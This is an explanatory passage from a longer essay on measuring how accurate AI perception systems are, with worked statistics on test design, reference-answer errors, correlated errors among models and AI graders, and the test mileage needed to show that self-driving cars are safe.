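The Princeton figures also apply only under certain conditions. The models the university names, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 4.1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't apply to their successors. The researchers didn't test the specialised products that police departments already buy. Public recordings are probably more dramatic than an ordinary shift, since most departments discard footage after 90 days unless an investigation needs it.

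Jihoon Chung, one of the two lead authors, told Princeton Engineering that even 95 percent accuracy would not be good enough for real use. Requiring more than 95 percent would be too strict if a model only picked out recordings for people to watch, which is the use the researchers have in mind. A false report of a gun would then take a reviewer a few minutes to check. A missed gun would be more serious, because people might never watch that recording.

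### Writing the conditions down first

Engineers who test self-driving cars define in writing the class of situations a test covers. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains two terms they need. The *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions a driving system is designed for. The *operational profile* is a probability distribution that gives how often each situation occurs in use. A tester needs the profile as well as the domain, because a domain may include rain without specifying how often it rains.

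For a plate reader, the conditions might cover the rear plates of cars and vans on roads with a 45 mph limit, photographed by a named model of camera at the recommended height, at any hour, in rain but not in snow. The testers then draw passing vehicles at random from, say, a month of traffic, without looking at the software's readings. If they wrote the conditions after seeing the results, they could exclude rain because the software had failed in it.

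The profile matters because overall accuracy is a weighted average. If condition *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the cases and the system's accuracy in it is *a*ᵢ, then

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The following figures are invented, but they show how much the weights can do:

| Condition | Plates read correctly | Share of traffic in June | Share of traffic in December |
|---|---|---|---|
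| Dry, by day | 98% | 75% | 40% |
| Dry, by night | 94% | 20% | 45% |
| Rain | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | | 96.3% | 93.5% |

The software has the same accuracy in each condition in both months, yet it makes nearly twice as many errors in December. A tester who checked equal numbers of plates in each condition and took a plain average would get 90.7 percent, which is wrong for both months. With the results for each condition, anyone who knows how much local traffic passes in each one can calculate the right figure.

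Written conditions can also be too favorable. Flock's claim to read 96 percent of characters correctly applies to optimal conditions, and a supplier can nearly always improve a score by narrowing the conditions. A buyer should therefore ask what share of its own cases meets them. If only 40 percent of a city's traffic does, the city has no accuracy figure for the other 60 percent.

### When a test score predicts future errors

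Once the conditions are fixed, the tester still has to get from the cases in the test to those that will come later. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this step requires. A test score is an average over *n* checked cases:

measured error = (1/*n*) × (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)

Here *e* is 1 for a wrong report and 0 for a right one, although other ways of scoring errors fit the same formula. The *expected error* is what the average would be over the whole population from which the cases came. The measured error is a good estimate of it under three conditions:

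1. The test data are independent of the system. In particular, nobody used them to train it.
2. The cases are independent random draws from one unchanging population.
3. There are enough of them.

All three conditions can be relaxed a little. A random sample from a fixed stock of cases is enough for the second, and the number of cases needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. But Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test the second condition directly. It serves as a guide to collecting data, so a user has to know both the score and how the testers found their cases.

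The first condition fails most plainly when test cases leak into the training data. A large network can memorise examples, so it may get the leaked cases right without being any good at new ones. If it has seen 30 percent of the test and remembers all of it, and is right on 80 percent of new cases, it will score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86

A leak can occur even if no picture appears in both the training data and the test. The same car may be photographed many times, and one Roseville driver's car set off at least six false alerts. If photographs of one car are split between the training data and the test, the network may do well because it has learned that plate. Testers can prevent this by keeping all the photographs of a car, or all the scans of a patient, in either the training data or the test. Leaks are harder to rule out in models trained on huge collections from the web. The *EgoPolice*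 videos were public before the test existed, so some models may have seen them in training, though without the students' labels.

Reusing a test breaks the first condition more slowly. Suppose a company tries 100 versions of its software on the same 1,000 plates. Every version is really 90 percent accurate, and their errors are unrelated. Chance alone will typically move a score about one percentage point either way, and the best of the 100 will probably score over 92 percent. If the company keeps that version and publishes its score, the score will probably overstate the version's accuracy by more than two percentage points. No version was trained on the test cases, but the company used them to choose which version to keep. It can get a fair score by testing the final version on fresh cases, as long as it uses them only once.

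ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have compared image-recognition systems since 2010, was an obvious candidate for damage from reuse. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, well-known models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same, and the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. Recht and colleagues took the smaller gap as a sign that reuse wasn't the cause, since years of tuning to the old test should not have made the gap shrink. They attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images.

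This is a different worry, because they had set out to sample the same kind of pictures and still got noticeably different scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet results are much better evidence of which model is best than of how often any model will be wrong. A ranking is enough for researchers who want to know whether the field is making progress, but a dispatcher with the best plate reader on the market still needs to test it on her own roads to learn how often it misreads a plate there.

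ImageNet also had at least ten people label each picture and dropped pictures on which they disagreed. That made the labels more accurate but the test less representative of real conditions. Dropping blurred plates from a test because the checkers can't agree on them has the same effect, and the score then applies only to plates that people find easy to read.

### Six test designs

Testers can get their cases in several ways, and a result means different things depending on which they used.

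| Design | Where the cases come from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out sample | Stored cases that the developers kept out of training | The error rate for cases from the same source |
| Results by condition | Any sample, sorted by light, place, subject and so on | Where the system is weak, and its error rate for a different mix of cases |
| Silent run | Live cases, with the system's reports hidden from staff | The error rate in the place of use, before anyone relies on the system |
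| Prospective trial | New cases, under a plan fixed in advance | Whether the system meets a stated standard when its intended users operate it |
| Stress test | Hard cases that testers pick or construct | Kinds of case in which the system fails |
| Simulation | Artificial cases | Likely failures in situations too rare or dangerous to wait for |

Developers usually get their accuracy figures from a held-out sample, which is easy to obtain. But the data in it were collected for another purpose, often with better equipment or more skilled operators than the system will have later. A prospective trial avoids this problem, and medicine has good examples.

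*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary-care sites in the United States. The developers had frozen the software beforehand. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after a few hours of training, because people like them would be using the system. A specialist reading centre provided the reference answers, using separate and more detailed images.

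The analysis covered 819 people. Of the 198 who had the disease, the system found 173, or 87.4 percent. Of the 621 who did not, it correctly classified 556 as disease-free, or 89.5 percent. The researchers had recruited extra patients at high risk, and correcting for this changed the two figures to 87.2 and 90.7 percent. The system passed, as the targets set in advance were 85 and 82.5 percent.

The trial is strong evidence about the system's reports on similar patients photographed in similar clinics, but weaker evidence about whether a particular positive result elsewhere is true. In the trial, 173 of the 238 positive reports (73 percent) were true. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, the corrected figures imply that about 51 percent would be true. The scores also leave out the roughly 4 percent of patients for whom the system could not produce a result. This is reasonable,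 since the system made no reports about them, but a clinic still has to send those patients to someone.

A silent run is a lighter alternative. The system reports on every new case, but the staff don't see the reports and decide as they always have. Somebody later compares the reports with the staff's decisions. A wrong report can't harm a patient or driver, and the system can't influence the staff's answers. Roseville could have settled its argument with Flock about the new software this way, by running the old and new versions on the same passing cars for a month and checking the plates on which they differed. It would also have needed to check a random sample of the other plates, because both versions might misread a plate in the same way. But a silent run can't show what people will do with the reports once they see them. Officers may trust them too much or stop reading them.

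### Hard cases against ordinary miles

A system that is rarely wrong will produce few errors in a random sample, so testers may want to seek out cases where it is likely to fail. Developers of self-driving cars have argued for years about whether to do this. In *mileage-based testing*, the car drives on real or simulated roads and meets situations as often as they naturally occur. In *scenario-based testing*, engineers divide the possible situations into types, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and test some examples of each. Much of the industry prefers scenarios, because proving a car safe by mileage could take millions or billions of miles.

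Zhao and colleagues show that neither method always does more for safety. They adapt a model from software testing in which a car has a single fault, and engineers who see the fault cause a failure remove it completely. Let *q* be the chance that the fault causes a failure in a random situation. After *t* random tests, the expected chance of failure is

*q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ

because the fault survives only if none of the tests revealed it. For scenario tests, the corresponding chance of survival depends on how many tests each type of situation gets and how likely a test of that type is to reveal the fault.

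Suppose there are 100 types of situation and 1,000 tests are available, so scenario testing gives each type ten. The fault occurs in only one type, where it causes a failure one time in ten. Scenario testing then has a 65 percent chance of revealing it. If that type makes up one in 1,000 of the situations met in ordinary driving, 1,000 random tests have only a 9.5 percent chance, and scenario testing is clearly better. But if the type makes up a fifth of ordinary driving, random tests are almost certain to reveal the fault, while scenario testing still has a 65 percent chance because it runs only ten tests of that type.

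A rare fault may not be worth much effort either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these would hardly change how often the software failed. That argument works when failures are about equally bad, but it is less convincing for a car, where one rare failure may kill somebody.

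Testing on random cases directly measures how often a system's reports are wrong, while testing on hard cases produces a list of circumstances in which to be careful about believing them. Such a list is much of what Duede thought a track record could not supply. The failure rate on hard cases alone isn't the error rate in ordinary use. For example, the vehicle network failed on 97 percent of poses, but vehicles on the road aren't in those poses 97 percent of the time. Testers can calculate the ordinary error rate from hard cases if they know how often each kind of case occurs, weight the results accordingly, and choose cases fairly within each kind, but engineers looking for failures usually don't choose cases fairly.

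### How far to trust a simulation

Testers often have to construct the hardest cases on a computer, and then the simulation itself needs checking. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called *risk estimation fidelity*. Testers estimate the failure rate once from real cases and once from simulated ones. The simulator passes if the two estimates are close enough with high enough probability:

Pr(|simulated rate − real rate| ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *α*

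The testers choose the tolerance *ε* and the permitted risk *α* beforehand. In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the probability that the two rates are close enough is 0.83, below the required 0.95. Doubling the number of simulated cases raises it only to 0.91. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 cases (2.9 percent) and just passes.

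They then run 50,000 simulated cases and find a failure rate of 2.83 percent, with very little sampling error. But the simulator may still be off by up to two percentage points in either direction, so the real rate lies between about 0.7 and 5.0 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The 500 real cases alone, by the usual approximation, give a range of about 2.1 to 4.7 percent with the same confidence. So in this example the simulated cases add nothing to what the road tests had already shown about the overall rate. A tighter tolerance would help, but showing that the simulator meets it would take more real cases.

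Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. But Zhao and colleagues note that a simulator can match the real failure rate and still produce quite different failures. They suggest that future versions of the measure should treat the two kinds of mismatch differently. Engineers lose some time on a failure that happens only in the simulator, but they may not discover a hazard the simulator leaves out until it occurs on the road.

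## Finding the true answers to check reports against

Testers learn nothing about a system's accuracy if the "true" answers come from that same system, however carefully they choose their cases. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver named Roxanne checks her fuel gauge only against its own readings, so even a gauge whose needle moved at random would have agreed with itself every time.

Philosophers mostly agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but they disagree about where she went wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks her mistake was believing the gauge on the first day, because nobody should believe a source without some earlier reason to think it reliable. Others think she may believe that the tank is full but may not conclude from such beliefs that the gauge works. Barnett finds this position hard to defend, because someone who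 justifiably believes that the tank is full, and sees that the gauge reads "full", can hardly stay undecided about whether the gauge is correct. Either way, Roxanne needs a way to measure the fuel that doesn't rely on the gauge. She could fill the tank and compare the amount on the pump's meter with the amount she expected from the gauge's reading.

Barnett's other character, Raymond, asks a stranger who may be a liar whether he is truthful, and believes the answer. Developers do something similar when they ask an AI model to review its own report. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had models list the objects in a picture and then edit the list while looking at the same picture. The models confirmed false entries at nearly the same rate as true ones. The review did improve the results of two of the three models on one collection of photographs, but the researchers could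 not explain why.

### Testing the first thermometers

The pump helps Roxanne only if its meter is right, and somebody must have checked the meter against something else. This leads to what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that if we must know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, we may never be able to start.

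Makers of early thermometers had this problem, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They marked the level of the liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To test that assumption, they needed to know the true temperature when the liquid stood halfway up, which required a thermometer they could already trust. The choice of liquid mattered, because an alcohol thermometer would read about 44 degrees in a bath where a mercury one read 50.

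In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type at least agreed with one another in the same bath. At high temperatures mercury thermometers did not, because their readings depended on the kind of glass. Air thermometers agreed well, even when he varied the density of the air inside. Regnault could therefore rule out mercury as a standard for high temperatures without knowing any true temperatures. But this test couldn't show that the air thermometers were right, since they might all have been wrong by the same amount.

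Chang also points out that people started from their own sense of hot and cold. It was a poor reference, but it agreed with the early instruments often enough to justify using them, and people later used the instruments to correct it. A reference can be useful even if it is less accurate than the system it checks, as long as testers allow for its mistakes.

### When the reference is wrong too

Suppose that a system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a person in the room, and is right 98 percent of the time. A tired employee who watches the same recordings supplies the reference answers and is right 95 percent of the time. The tester sees only how often the two agree. That depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same recordings:

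| | Errors are independent | The system errs only where the employee also errs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93.1% | 95% |
| Only the system right | 4.9% | 3% |
| Only the employee right | 1.9% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 0.1% | 2% |
| Agreement | 93.2% | 97% |

If a system that is right 98 percent of the time is checked against an employee who is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the system appears to be right 93.2 percent of the time. It looks worse than the employee although it is better. Even a perfect system would appear to be right only 95 percent of the time. If the system errs only where the employee does, it appears to be right 97 percent of the time. A system that copied all of the employee's answers, including the mistakes, would appear perfect although it was right only 95 percent of the time.

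A tester who knows the reference's accuracy *r* and can rely on independence can correct the figure:

true accuracy = (agreement − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1)

With 93.2 percent agreement, this gives (0.932 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.98, as it should. With 97 percent agreement, it gives 102 percent, which is impossible and shows that the errors were not independent. Errors that aren't independent won't always produce an impossible result. Without assuming independence, 93.2 percent agreement with a reference that is 95 percent accurate is compatible with any true accuracy from 88.2 to 98.2 percent.

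Testers often send only the disagreements to a better judge, such as a second employee with more time. This works well in the first column, where the judge sees 6.8 percent of the recordings, finds that the system was right about most of them, and estimates its accuracy at 98.1 percent. In the second column, the judge sees only the employee's errors, so the system appears 100 percent accurate even though it and the employee both got 2 percent of the recordings wrong.

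### Cases that nobody checks

Roseville's police checked only the plates that set off alerts, so their record can't show how many wanted cars drove past unnoticed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a search with the same limit, in which astronomers looked for the bright trails that asteroids leave across pictures from the Hubble space telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 trails by eye, and the researchers trained a neural network on their answers. The network then flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them (68 percent).

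Doboszewski and Elder count this expert confirmation as a reason to consider the network reliable, although nobody could see how it worked. The confirmation is a good reason to believe a confirmed trail, but it gives only the predictive value of the network's flags. Of the confirmed trails, 670 matched known objects, and known asteroids could help show how many trails the network missed. Astronomers can calculate which known asteroids crossed a picture and count how many of those the network flagged.

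The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the cases in which the system stayed silent. Suppose that software searches 100,000 clips from police body cameras for drawn guns. It flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 700 of them. They then watch 1,000 of the other 99,000 clips, chosen at random, and find five guns. That suggests about 5/1,000 × 99,000 = 495 missed guns in all, and a sensitivity of

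700 / (700 + 495) ≈ 59 percent

The estimate is rough because it depends on five clips. Two guns in the sample would have given 78 percent, and eight would have given 47 percent. For something as rare as a wanted car, a sample of 1,000 silent cases would probably contain no misses.

Reviewers can improve the odds by looking harder where misses are likely, for example at night or where a second system disagrees. They divide the cases into groups, check some at random in each group, and scale up each result:

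estimated errors = sum over groups of (errors found × cases in the group / cases checked)

Some reports from every group need to be checked, including groups that look safe. Shi and colleagues asked three AI models where to click on a screenshot to carry out an instruction. On 499 of 600 tasks the three answers fell close together, and the procedure accepted one without further comparison. The accepted answer was wrong on 29 of those tasks. Someone who reviewed only the other 101 tasks would have found 27 errors and missed these 29, which were 52 percent of the total.

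### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

Sometimes no better judge is available, only several sources of unknown accuracy. *Latent-class* methods estimate each source's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the sources. They are called "latent" because the true answer is hidden. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known version in 1979.

The idea is easiest to see with three sources that answer yes-or-no questions, if each is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Let *p*₁ be the accuracy of the first source and *A*₁₂ the share of cases on which the first and second agree. If their errors are independent, then

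2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

and the same holds for the other two pairs. That makes three equations for three unknowns. Writing *c*₁₂ for 2*A*₁₂ − 1, and so on, the solution for the first source is

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

Suppose the system and the employee agree on 93.2 percent of recordings, the system and a motion sensor on 88.4 percent, and the employee and the sensor on 86 percent. The right-hand side is 0.864 × 0.768 / 0.72 = 0.9216, so 2*p*₁ − 1 is 0.96 and the system is 98 percent accurate. The same calculation gives 95 percent for the employee and 90 percent for the sensor. The tester doesn't need to know the true answer for any recording, but does have to assume that the sources do better than guessing.

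Now suppose the system is wrong only on recordings the employee also gets wrong, so the two agree on 97 percent of recordings, and nothing else changes. The calculation then estimates the system's accuracy at just over 100 percent, the employee's at 97 and the sensor's at 88. It overestimates the accuracy of two sources that make the same mistakes and underestimates the accuracy of the one that disagrees with them, though that one may be right.

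The full method estimates the base rate and each source's sensitivity and specificity. With three sources there are seven unknowns, and the observed patterns of answers supply exactly seven independent numbers, so none are left to test the assumption that the sources' errors are independent. A fourth source supplies extra numbers that can be used for this test. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that such estimates usually assume independent errors and fail when models share them. Some versions allow for dependence, but the tester has to assume its form. Independence can fail even between sources with nothing in common, because a dark recording is hard for all of them.

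### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed, so that each version served as the other's reference.

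Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. For reference answers they used a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the gold version's.

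Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight failed together. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 programs, including the gold one, might share an unnoticed mistake, but such a mistake would only have strengthened their conclusion.

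Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 cases. On the million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

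Ron and colleagues nonetheless conclude that voting is useful. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. One very bad program accounts for much of the difference. It failed 10,469 times, but two better programs could nearly always outvote it. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but the worst groups still failed on 419 cases because at least two of their members had the same fault.

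### Checking one AI system against another

Human checkers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another. The grader's value as a reference depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In another, from 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

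Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which models follow paths through a picture and answer with a sequence of eight colours. Many wrong sequences are possible, but when two runs of one model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on 260 of their clicking tasks. A second call to the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of its errors, while a different model repeated 29 to 48 percent. When disagreement was used to flag possible errors by GPT-6.1, a second call caught four of its 23 errors and the other model caught 14, missing nine. The other model also flagged 14 percent of all tasks, compared with 4 percent for the second call, so somebody would have to review more than three times as many tasks.

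Adding more models to a vote helps less than one might expect from their number, because their errors are correlated. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) asked 17 models from eight families questions about pictures. From the correlations between their errors, he estimates that the 17 were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. On one test, their weighted vote was right 86.7 percent of the time and the best single model 86.3 percent. A vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but a user without the answers could not tell which one.

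How often two sources are wrong together depends on their error rates, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and on the correlation *ρ* between their errors. For yes-or-no questions, Gorbett and colleagues write it as

both wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

They tested 15 models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in the models' written answers. If the errors of the system and the employee in the earlier example had that correlation, the two would both be wrong on 0.9 percent of recordings rather than 0.1 percent, and they would agree on 94.7 percent.

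The formula also shows why choosing a checker from a different company may achieve little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when they read the activity in another way. A checker that makes fewer errors may be a better choice than one that merely makes different errors.

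Using a model as the reference also distorts comparisons between systems. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the truth and scoring other models against them. Less accurate models scored too high because some of their errors matched the judge's, while more accurate models scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. They recommend using true answers to measure the distortion for each pair of model and judge. A model can then grade all the cases while people check a random sample, including cases on which the models agree.

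One kind of shared error can be detected without knowing the true answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models each statement and its opposite, such as "there is a person in the room" and "there is nobody in the room". If both models accept both statements, both are wrong about one of them. Such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the errors shared by the models' written answers, depending on the test. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which can't be told apart from a correct answer unless the true answer is known. Training a model to be consistent would make these contradictions rarer but wouldn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

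### Pictures of black holes

All these checks are easier if someone can sometimes go and look. (Facts that the system may know more about than any checker raise further difficulties.) Nobody can go and look at a black hole, for example. The Event Horizon Telescope, which published the first image of one in 2019, links radio telescopes around the world to get the resolution of a single instrument nearly as wide as the Earth. But the telescopes collect only a small part of the signal that such an instrument would, so many very different images fit the data. Algorithms choose among them by adding assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

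The researchers therefore had to determine which features of the image came from the black hole and which from the assumptions. For two of their algorithms, they used simulated data from simple shapes whose true appearance they knew, including a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. An algorithm that always drew a ring would fail on the disc. They also processed the real data with several methods and many settings. Doboszewski and Elder explain that the team accepted the ring because it appeared throughout, but treated the positions of bright spots on it as artifacts because they varied with the method. The images of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy were less uniform, falling into four groups, three with a ring and one without.

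The official images did not use machine learning, but the observations are piling up faster than the team can process them, and neural networks would be quicker. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the team could trust such a network without being able to see how it works. They set four conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices may have introduced.
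- The network first reproduces known results in an area that other methods have already explored.
- Beyond that area, its results agree with those of independent methods.

A network that monitors the same two black holes at the same resolution could meet the third condition, because researchers can check any surprising results against the older algorithms. Sharper images need the fourth, where the difficulty is independence. A machine-learning method called PRIMO has produced a picture of the first black hole about twice as sharp as the original. It was trained on more than 30,000 simulated images of black holes. Its makers chose the black hole's mass for those simulations partly on the basis of the team's 2019 result, so if PRIMO's picture agrees with the 2019 one, some of that agreement was built in.

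The older methods are not fully independent of one another either, since they all start from the same telescope data. Comparing them can expose an error that one algorithm introduced, but not one already in the recordings. The team needed new observations to check for that second kind of error, and the image it made from data collected in 2018 shows a ring of the same size.

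## How many correct reports are enough

Each reference answer takes somebody time to produce, so testers want to know the fewest they need. Suppose a city wants to claim that its license plate reader misreads at most one plate in 1,000. It picks passing vehicles at random, has people check the readings, and finds no mistakes in the first 100. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a reader that misreads one plate in 100 would still get through 100 plates without a mistake about 37 percent of the time.

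### A record without errors

If a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it is right *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester makes *n* large enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is about 3/*p*. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 plates.

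If the reader gets all 2,995 right, the city can claim "with 95 percent confidence" that the error rate is at most one in 1,000. This means that a reader with a higher error rate would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time, not that the claim has a 95 percent probability of being true. A city that tested 100 readers with higher error rates could still expect to pass up to five of them.

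If the system makes one mistake, the tester can continue but needs more cases. The test must include enough cases that a system with error rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of making one error or none. For an error rate of one in 1,000, that means about 4,740 cases.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 103 |
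| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 10,510 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | about 47,440 | about 105,130 |

The tester should choose a column before starting. Suppose the city plans to check 2,995 plates, finds one misread, and continues to 4,740, hoping to find no more. A reader with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

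Even a record with no errors is weak evidence that a long run of future reports will all be correct. If every possible error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then after *n* correct reports the probability that the next *n* will all be correct is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about one half when *n* is large. After 2,995 correct reports, the next one is almost certainly right, but there is about an even chance of at least one mistake in the next 2,995.

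### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a case and each death as an error. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To claim with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, their makers would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

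Measuring the death rate is much harder than setting a limit on it. To estimate any rare error rate to within 20 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, a tester has to observe about

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 errors

however rare the errors are. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Showing an improvement can take even longer. If *λ*₀ is the human death rate per mile and *λ* is the cars' lower one, the distance needed for an 80 percent chance of showing the difference is

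miles = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*)]²

For cars that are 20 percent safer than human drivers, this comes to more than 11 billion miles. Five billion miles would give an even chance of showing the improvement. Halving the difference between the two death rates roughly quadruples the distance needed, so small improvements are nearly impossible to show. Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles for cars that are 5 percent safer. But if the cars had only a fifth of the human death rate, 580 million miles would give an 87 percent chance of showing that they were safer, since two deaths or fewer in that distance would be enough.

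Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before putting them on sale. They thought their figures were optimistic because they treated the human death rate as fixed and known, although it had been 1.73 per 100 million miles as recently as 1994. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Showing a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate would take about 161 million miles.

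### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 had already made a similar argument about software whose failure could kill people: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises the problem, some systems have to be so reliable that demonstrating their reliability by failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing.

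A common target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the zero-error formula, showing that a system meets this target takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one machine. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers cannot get round this by combining separately tested versions of a program. Suppose two versions each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the system fails about once in a billion hours, and engineers can test each version in a reasonable time. But nobody can confirm independence at such low failure rates without the tests that the method was meant to avoid. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed together far more often than independence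 predicts. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps, but not enough to support such extreme claims.

The system may well be as reliable as its makers hope, even though testing can't establish it. For many perception systems this doesn't matter much, because someone can catch an error before it does harm. Roseville's dispatchers check every alert, so the city doesn't need a plate reader that errs only once in a billion readings. A driverless car is more like the aircraft, because it has no driver to catch an error.

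### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project is now Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's main finding that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

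Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. By the same formula that gave 96 errors, 180 crashes are enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 15 percent. Chance can't explain a gap this large, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

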